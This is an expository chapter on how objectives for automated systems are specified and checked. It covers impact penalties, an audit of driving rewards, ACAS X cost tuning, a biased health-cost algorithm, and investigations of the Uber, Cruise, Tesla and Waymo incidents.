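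Many of these methods need a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that an inaccurate model can fail to predict a plan's side effects, so the penalty would miss them. An accurate model can also cause problems, because in a chaotic world almost any action eventually changes the details of the weather. An agent that could predict this would see a large deviation from what would have happened if it did nothing, whatever it did. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures, but in 2021 they knew of no working version.

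Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. In the SafeLife experiments, an approximation was workable in a world of that size but removed only part of the damage. A certifier would have to judge the trained policy by its test results, because knowing that it was trained with a penalty is not enough to establish how much harm it still causes.

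Even a perfect measurement of change would not show whether the change was good. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a kilogram of poison and another produces three kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the AI will choose the poison. Adjusting the penalty does not help, because the AI will shut the plant down if the penalty is high and still choose the smaller mass if it is lower. The engineers could specify which substances are harmful, but they would then be listing harms again.

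Penalizing change is most dangerous when the safe action has a large impact. Emergency braking changes a car's speed and position far more than continuing to drive does, and if it saves someone's life, the outcome differs greatly from a baseline in which that person died. In Turner and colleagues' pallet test, an agent passed by letting the pallet reach the worker. If the pallet had been about to crush the worker, stopping it would have been a rescue, but a penalty that measures only change could treat the two cases the same way. Engineers could switch the penalty off in emergencies, but they would first have to specify every situation that counts as one.

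## Inspecting the objectives that engineers have written

Engineers can look for mistakes in an objective before they train anything with it. If they have written it as a formula, they can calculate the score it gives to each of two imagined outcomes and ask whether people would rank those outcomes the same way. For the hospital robot, this takes only a few sums. A reviewer who thought of the emergency exit would see that blocking it does not lower the robot's score.

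### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks to inspect the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for automated cars. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten described its task completely.

| Check | What a reviewer looks for |
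|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, not for its results |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that the reward ranks differently from people |
| Risk tolerance | A higher crash rate than people would accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that appears in training because it earns reward |
| Missing attributes | Results that people care about and the reward ignores |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result |
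| Trial and error | Weights that designers adjusted until the agent drove well |
| Incomplete description | Settings, such as time limits, that a publication leaves out |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. The other four only give warnings.

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used reward shaping, rewarding habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. Shaping can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A real cost, such as fuel, can also conflict with safety, but if designers weight it correctly, people would want the resulting trade-off. Being in the centre of the lane has no value in itself that could justify such a trade-off. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the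 publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail discussed such a guarantee.

All eight research teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them until the agent drove satisfactorily. This may be why the audit found no blatant loopholes, since the designers would have noticed a car driving in circles to collect points. But they tuned each reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, and nobody knows how it would work with a different algorithm or length of training.

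To check each reward's preference order, the researchers imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that stays parked. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those scored the car that crashes higher.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. Total damage in a collision costs 0.00002 points, and leaving the lane completely costs 2. On a journey of one kilometre, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour and crashes halfway scores

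500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501.

The parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives safely scores 1,003. The crash lowers the score substantially only because the car misses the second half of the journey. The penalty for the damage itself is smaller than the reward for a millimetre of progress.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The other two rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes they would tolerate. Let *G* be the total reward for a journey, and let *p* be the proportion of journeys that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

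*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

Rearranging this gives the number of successful journeys for each crash:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)] / [*G*(success) − *G*(parked)].

One of the two rewards, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, trains a car to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it gets across. The calculation assumes a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds.

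1. A successful crossing takes 20 time steps, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
3. A parked car waits for all 100 steps and scores −1.
4. The number of successes per crash is therefore (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5.06, which makes *p* about 0.835.
5. Adding half a crossing for the crash itself gives 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or about 110 metres per crash.

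Any car that averages more than 110 metres between crashes therefore scores better by driving than by staying parked.

Whether the reward favours driving over staying parked depends partly on the time limit, which Knox and colleagues suspect designers usually choose to keep training manageable. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where something blocked the car's view, so a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still took 4 seconds, the reward would favour driving even with fewer than two successes per crash, although drivers should be most careful at these intersections.

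The other reward came from a system called LeTS-Drive, which drives through crowds, and its indifference point was 1.02 kilometres per crash. (The audit prints a score of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and it is this second number that leads to 1.02 kilometres.)

For comparison, the researchers estimated how far American drivers travel between crashes that the police record. They took the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash most often, and multiplied it by 37 to represent a driver of that age over the legal alcohol limit. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver.

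By that ratio, the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 kilometres per crash. To require the same distance per crash of a car at Isele's intersection, engineers would have to set the crash penalty at about 180,000 points instead of 10.

The comparison is rough. The police never hear about many minor collisions, while a simulator counts every one. Also, one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads. Neither point comes close to explaining a 2,000-fold difference.

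More importantly, an indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. All these rewards score a safe arrival above a crash, so they favour safe driving when it takes no extra time. The low crash penalty matters when driving safely takes longer. At Isele's intersection, crossing one second sooner saves 0.05 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a success. The reward therefore favours saving the second if this adds less than about a 1 in 220 chance of a crash, though no sensible driver would accept a risk near that limit to save a second.

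Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties low, because an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a severe penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a better policy, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. They did not test either remedy and leave that work to others.

No replication or rebuttal of the nine calculations seems to have been published, but later researchers have taken up the criticism. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating a driving reward, and judged the eight checks hard to apply. Nobody can work out by hand every undesired behaviour that a reward might encourage in traffic. This objection is fair for the search for loopholes, but less so for comparing a crash with a parked car, which needs only a few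 lines of arithmetic. The review recommends building an automatic method, perhaps starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the inspection. Designers describe the reward as an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. They must still think of a property to check, such as whether the comfort reward always falls when the car accelerates or turns at more than 80 per cent of its maximum. A program then checks whether the property holds for the automaton combined with a model of the car. If it does not, the program produces a counterexample, and the designers can correct the reward before training begins.

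### Costs for an aircraft warning system

The audited rewards came from research projects, so they are weak evidence about the objectives of cars on sale. Aviation has an example of an objective that engineers developed for regulators to approve. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. Its designers wrote its rules by hand, and the rules interact so much that a small set of changes took nearly six years. RTCA, a US standards body, accepted a successor called ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

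The engineers who developed ACAS X wrote a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and a list of costs, rather than rules for when to warn a pilot. A near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large cost. Giving the pilot an instruction, strengthening it, or reversing it from "climb" to "descend" each has a small cost. A computer then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. The mathematics is the same as in reinforcement learning, with costs in place of rewards, but the computer calculates the policy from the model instead of learning it by trial and error.

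Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the calculation:

1. The engineers divide the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, which differ in features such as relative altitude, climb rate and time until a possible collision.
2. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and assigns the large cost to states in which the aircraft are too close.
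3. It moves back one step in time. For each possible instruction, it averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their probability, and adds the cost of the instruction itself.
4. It records these costs, marks the cheapest choice and moves back another step.

This took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. The result is a table that the aircraft's computer consults once a second.

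If the penalty were 10,000 for a near-collision and 1 for a single alert, the system would give the alert only if doing so reduced the probability of a near-collision by more than one in 10,000. The ratio of the two penalties sets the system's tolerance for risk, much as the indifference point measures it for a driving reward.

Penalizing warnings is meant to limit false alarms, because pilots who hear them constantly stop trusting the warnings. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, ACAS X engineer Castle says that a system could be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots all the time, but it also has to be usable. In some situations, more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came during normal, safe flying.

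The penalties also lead to behaviour that nobody wrote down. In a simplified version that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the system gives no instruction when a collision is less than five seconds away, because the instruction would come too late to help and would still incur a penalty. The real model allows for pilots who react faster, so it still gives instructions after that point. When both aircraft are level and at almost the same height, waiting to see which one ends up higher can carry the lowest penalty. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it avoids instructions that the system would soon have to reverse.

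### Tuning the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports nine rounds of tuning the costs over 15 months. The first version already made near-collisions much rarer than TCAS did, but it produced nearly five times as many reversals. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the encounter.

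The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The latest version produced about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. Early versions also too often told pilots to climb or descend when a milder instruction would have been enough, so the team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty for the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised speed. The system eventually issued 28 per cent fewer of these disruptive instructions than TCAS.

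After each round, the team ran ACAS X and TCAS on more than 100,000 encounters recorded by radar and on millions generated by a statistical model. Experts listed where ACAS X did worse than TCAS, ranked the problems and identified which costs to change. They also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. The team aimed to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The latest version did so on nearly all of them, although it strengthened its instructions 6 per cent more often.

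This resembles the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues criticise, but the ACAS X team judged each version by separate measures of safety, disruption and acceptability to pilots, so it could tell when a change to the costs had made something else worse. Knox and colleagues also accept revisions that follow from a better understanding of what people want, which the team gained by learning that pilots distrust reversals.

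Someone still has to decide how much disruption to accept for a small gain in safety. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations among those with a stake in that decision. A nine-month flight trial across the United States also revealed problems that simulation had not, which required changes to the logic for traffic alerts. These alerts warn pilots of nearby aircraft without telling them what to do.

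Inspecting the objective of ACAS X would not have revealed every fault. In 2012, the system gave 38 per cent more instructions than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace this to its model of aircraft behaviour, which left out such approaches because they are rarely dangerous unless someone makes a mistake. The system therefore treated a normal landing as a likely conflict. Engineers later made a separate table for parallel runways.

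### Near-collisions that the system causes

A warning system can send an aircraft into a collision that it would otherwise have missed. Holland and colleagues counted near-collisions induced this way separately from unresolved ones, which happen with or without the system. The table converts their results to rates per 10,000 near-collisions that would occur without either system.

| | Unresolved | Induced | Total |
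|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 190 | 162 | 360 |
| ACAS X | 67 | 81 | 148 |

(The published TCAS components add up to slightly less than the published total.)

ACAS X halved the induced near-collisions and cut the unresolved ones by about two-thirds, so the induced share of the remaining danger rose from 45 to 55 per cent. The total alone would not have shown this change. The distinction matters because the people on board in an induced case would have been safe without the system, and the team usually gave these cases more attention.

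Engineers can precisely measure induced near-collisions, a negative side effect, by simulating the same encounter with and without the system. This amounts to using the inaction baseline, which suits a warning system better than a car because pilots and air traffic controllers carry on as before if the system stays silent. The accuracy of the count is still limited by how well the simulation models traffic and pilot behaviour.

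Katz and colleagues describe how researchers have since compressed ACAS X tables into neural networks and used formal methods to prove properties of those networks. Such proofs address whether the network gives the right instruction, but not whether the costs in the system's objective were right.

### Rules that ignore accidents between others

An instruction that keeps one aircraft away from a second can also send it towards a third. Automated cars can cause similar problems for other road users, and one well-known set of driving rules does not require the cars to avoid doing so.

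Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six rules meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) translates four of the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Ordinary logic suits this job badly because obligation differs from necessity. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but a car that ought to stay in its lane may leave it. Engineers also need to work out what a car should do after it has broken a rule, such as returning to its lane if it should not have pulled out.

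The translation exposed problems in rules that sound sensible. One such rule is that right of way is "given, not taken". Cars could obey it by all waiting for ever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty on the group to let somebody go. Under their first version of the rule, a car sliding through a junction on a wet road, unable to stop, could comply only by making every other driver give way. A plain version of the rule against hitting a car from behind would still apply when a collision had become unavoidable, so the revised version prohibits a car from causing a collision it could have avoided.

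Their most serious finding concerns accidents between other vehicles. Suppose an automated car brakes repeatedly for no good reason. The driver behind brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. The argument has four steps:

1. The automated car could have avoided contributing to this accident.
2. The rules make a car responsible only for possible accidents between itself and others. They therefore allow it not to refrain from contributing to an accident between two other cars.
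3. In this logic, choosing not to refrain from doing something is equivalent to doing it.
4. The rules therefore allow the car to contribute to the accident.

The third step is a theorem, but the second is an interpretation that the designers of the rules might dispute. Another rule requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another one, and a generous reading might cover this case, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left it out because they considered it too vague to formalise. Their argument also shows only what the rules permit, not how any real car drives. But if engineers trained a car to save time within these rules, the rules would not discourage it from causing trouble for the traffic behind.

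Such a gap could also carry over to rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses the same rules to build a reward that measures risk more realistically than earlier driving rewards did. This may well improve on a flat penalty for crashing, but a reward that measures only the car's own risk would still leave out accidents between other road users.

### A health score that predicted spending

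Health organisations in the United States use software to decide which patients should get extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm, whose objective fits in one line. It scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost. *Augmentation or erosion?* repeats industry estimates that organisations apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

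Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but spending also depends on whether patients can get care, so cost is an imperfect stand-in for need. Suppose two people are equally ill. One sees a doctor regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient as needing more help.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores. Of the patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection for extra help, 17.7 per cent were Black. Correcting the disparity would raise this to 46.5 per cent. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*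 also cites both percentages.

Some obvious checks would have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a test of accuracy would have found nothing wrong. A comparison with the patient population would also have been reassuring, because Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those selected. The bias became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker.

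Anyone who read the label's definition could have asked, before training, whether cost was a fair measure of need. Answering that question also required medical records, though not necessarily many. The researchers who drew attention to the equal accuracy also developed a method called AEquity and tested it on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data available to them. They compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions) and report that a sample of this size was enough to find the least biased one.

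*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one centre, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But wherever patients differ in their access to care, a model that uses predicted spending to measure need will underestimate the needs of those who get less care. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version of the algorithm whose predictions were fairer and more accurate.

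### Objectives that nobody has written down

Reviewers could question the cost label because the designers had chosen it explicitly. Engineers often train a system to copy people's decisions instead, which leaves little in the formula to question. In Amazon's recruitment tool, for example, the preference for men came from past hiring decisions, not the formula.

Engineers can also learn a reward from demonstrations, by searching for one that would explain how a good driver behaves. In older methods, engineers choose the attributes, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the algorithm learns only their weights. A reviewer can read the list of attributes and notice that it leaves out noise or passenger comfort, but has no such list to check when a neural network represents the whole reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* adds that learned rewards need a lot of good data, generalise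 poorly and may lead to unexpected behaviour.

Some of the checks still work on a learned reward because they need only its scores. Engineers can have the network score a crash and a parked car, then compare the two. But careful drivers almost never crash, so their demonstrations show little about how bad a crash is, and the network's score for one may be close to arbitrary. If the engineers added recordings of crashes, someone would have to decide how much worse each crash was than a late arrival, which is the judgement they had hoped to avoid.

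Knox and colleagues see no way to fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in a car. Their checks can catch a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked, but a learned reward could pass that test and still undervalue something that neither the demonstrators nor the reviewers thought of.

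## Investigations of deployed systems

Engineers and reviewers overlook some omissions in a machine's objective until the machine harms someone in public use. Investigators can then reconstruct the event from the machine's recordings, often to a fraction of a second, and compare what it did with what its engineers designed it to do.

If a machine followed its design, its designers may have left out an important requirement, or they may have known about a danger and given it too little weight. In both cases the design differs from what people wanted. A perception error, such as mistaking a person for a bicycle, is a failure to do what the engineers intended. Organisational failures, such as poor supervision, can turn any of these into an accident, and most accidents combine several of these failures.

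Ullrich and colleagues write that developers usually build driving systems from separate modules and use machine learning in some of them, such as perception and prediction. Engineers write many of the other rules by hand. A faulty hand-written rule can make a system act against people's intentions, just as a faulty reward can, but it is not evidence about the effects of training.

### The test car in Tempe

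On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

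| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or driving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
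| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency but held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was crossing the road steadily, but the system repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her speed. But it never accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might try to cross away from a marked crossing.

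The system also had special rules for emergencies:

1. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking too abruptly, the system did nothing for one second. This gave it time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to act.
2. If it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it then braked as hard as they allowed.
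3. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even at its braking limit, it needed about 27 metres to stop. Braking at that limit immediately would have reduced the speed at which it hit the woman to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could increase, which would have kept the impact speed nearer 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber also let braking increase faster.

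Uber's software did not allow for people crossing away from marked crossings, a requirement the company could have foreseen. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met them.

Uber introduced the delay in emergency responses because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that programming the car to brake in an emergency only if braking would prevent a crash increased the danger. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars so both systems could run together.

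The system also made a perception error by never classifying the woman as a pedestrian. But the NTSB considered such errors inevitable in a system under development and criticised Uber for not managing the risk. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, to account for jaywalking, and to brake to reduce the force of a crash. It also gradually removed the one-second delay. These changes made the car safer even if it still misclassified people.

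The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which it believed had led to poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Cameras in the car recorded where the operator looked, but Uber rarely used such tools to check that operators were watching the road.

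### The Cruise pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a law firm to review its response and an engineering consultancy to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

1. The woman stepped onto a crossing against the signal as the Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane accelerated towards it. The Cruise car's learned prediction model expected her to be out of the way in time. While she crossed its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph.
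2. Oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The paths that the Cruise system predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.
3. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It could have avoided her by braking at once, but it sent the command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.
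4. The car ran over her and stopped. It had registered the impact as coming from the side, so it set off again a twentieth of a second later to pull over.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her trapped body made a wheel slip, and this triggered another stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The consultants found no hardware failure or software fault. In its recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise said it had designed the car to reduce both danger and disruption after a collision, often by pulling out of traffic. That works after a minor scrape between two cars, but if someone is under the car, moving it injures them further.

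Cruise had therefore left out an important requirement, that the car establish where everyone is before moving. Koopman argues that this should include anyone who might be underneath. The car also failed to account for a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, an omission similar to the gap that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found in Mobileye's driving rules.

Pulling over immediately was also a bad trade-off. Remote staff could see and hear the scene within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman thinks a short wait would have been worth the disruption. He suspects that public criticism of stalled Cruise cars encouraged the company to clear the road quickly. This is plausible, but the published reports do not establish the designers' motives.

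The car also lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her, and its sensors had a poor view of her just before the second impact. A mapping error contributed to its decision to move, though it was already in the lane nearest the kerb. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging. Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said that with this update the car would have stayed where it was.

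Organisational failures made matters worse after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Cruise first graded the crash as minor. More than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging by the time it briefed regulators the next day, but Cruise did not volunteer this to its main regulators. Its first two written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November.

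The two company-commissioned reports gave outsiders far more detail than they would otherwise have had, but neither covered Cruise's wider safety practices, and the company redacted much of the technical report. Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, yet its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length and omitted GM's. According to Fortune (2024), the investigators could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

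Koopman also objects that the consultants kept changing the standard of comparison. They excused the late braking because a reasonable person could not have reacted in time, though they acknowledged that a computer could have. But they judged the decision to accelerate towards a woman on a crossing by how confident the machine was that she would be out of the way. California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when approaching someone on a crossing. To determine whether a car is as safe as a careful driver, a certifier would have to apply one standard to the whole sequence of events.

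### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall involved no accident and no perception error. In October 2020, the company gave some cars a feature that let them pass through junctions with a stop sign on every road without stopping completely. The car could do this only under conditions listed in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022):

- The driver had turned the feature on.
- The car was approaching such a junction at less than 5.6 mph.
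- It detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- It had a good enough view.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the "rolling stop" feature of its Full Self-Driving Beta software in 53,822 vehicles. The feature let cars pass through some all-way stop intersections without coming to a complete stop. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

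Tesla's engineers had deliberately specified when a car could go through a stop sign without stopping, so the problem was the trade-off they had chosen. Claims Journal (2022) quoted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear. NHTSA and Tesla therefore agreed about what the car did but disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable. A weakness in Musk's argument is that the car could respond only to road users it had detected, and a full stop allows more time to notice a cyclist whom the cameras missed at first.

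Because the rule was hand-written, the case reveals little about learned behaviour, but it does show the advantage of an explicit rule. The regulator could discuss the rule with Tesla and have it removed before anyone was hurt.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after a media report about one of its cars passing a stopped bus in Atlanta. The next month, the school district in Austin, Texas, said it knew of 19 such violations since the start of the school year, according to Asianet Newsable's *After NHTSA, US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Behavior*.

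Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. The violations continued. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that by late January Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine since the previous May. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

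The NTSB opened its own inquiry in January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarised the preliminary findings, which include an account of one violation in Austin. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

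The car had stopped, so a missing requirement does not explain this violation. The system could not confidently interpret its sensor data, and the remote worker who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty made a mistake. The design also let the car pass the bus after a single wrong answer. But one violation is not enough to explain the others, some of which may not have involved remote staff.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the number of vehicles involved at 2,895. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA closed its earlier inquiry and will now look for the cause of these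 later incidents, but it has not concluded that the remedy failed.

The total number of incidents is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have received no citations since March. This could be true even if most of the incidents followed the software update, since they may have happened during the winter, and cars can pass buses without being cited. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after it.

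Waymo's defence has the same weakness. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says there had been no collisions and that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Human drivers greatly outnumber Waymo cars, so comparing totals does not show which group is more likely to pass a bus illegally. The NTSB expected its inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, so the final report would come in early 2027.

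A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, based on video, she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly in front of it. In early accounts, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The Waymo stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. That sequence is close to what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise crash.

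Waymo said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only the reaction to a child already in the road, not whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 mph beside a line of cars outside a school. That question is an instance of the semantic gap. NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including at the start and end of the school day.

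### What one investigation can establish

An investigation can establish with some confidence what happened, what the design required and which changes might have prevented the harm. In the Tempe case, a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy and an ordinary Volvo of the same model. With its emergency braking on, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This is good evidence that switching off the braking in the Tempe car mattered.

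Singling out one cause is harder. An attentive operator, a working Volvo braking system or better predictions about pedestrians might each have saved the woman in Tempe. The NTSB listed the operator's inattention first, but an engineer deciding what to change could reasonably start with the software. Similarly, the Cruise crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian. Koopman accepts this but points out that driverless cars will always have to deal with other people's mistakes.

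Investigators also cannot calculate from one accident how often a fault will cause harm. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if they had made 50,000 identical and independent trips without a death, the risk could still have been as high as one death in about 17,000 trips, at 95 per cent confidence. A system can therefore have a dangerous omission despite a long record without accidents.

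### Harm without a crash

A driverless car can also harm people by standing still. Before the October crash, San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that Cruise cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A stalled taxi that delays a fire engine can harm people in a burning building several streets away, but the taxi's recordings would show only a safe stop.

From December 2022 to August 2024, NHTSA investigated stalling and sudden braking by Cruise's cars. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 7,632 cases of hard braking and ten crashes to which Cruise cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The table of incidents leaves out stalled cars. The investigators recognised that a stalled car could be dangerous, depending on where it was and whether other drivers could see it, but none of the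 stalls they reviewed had led to a crash or injury.

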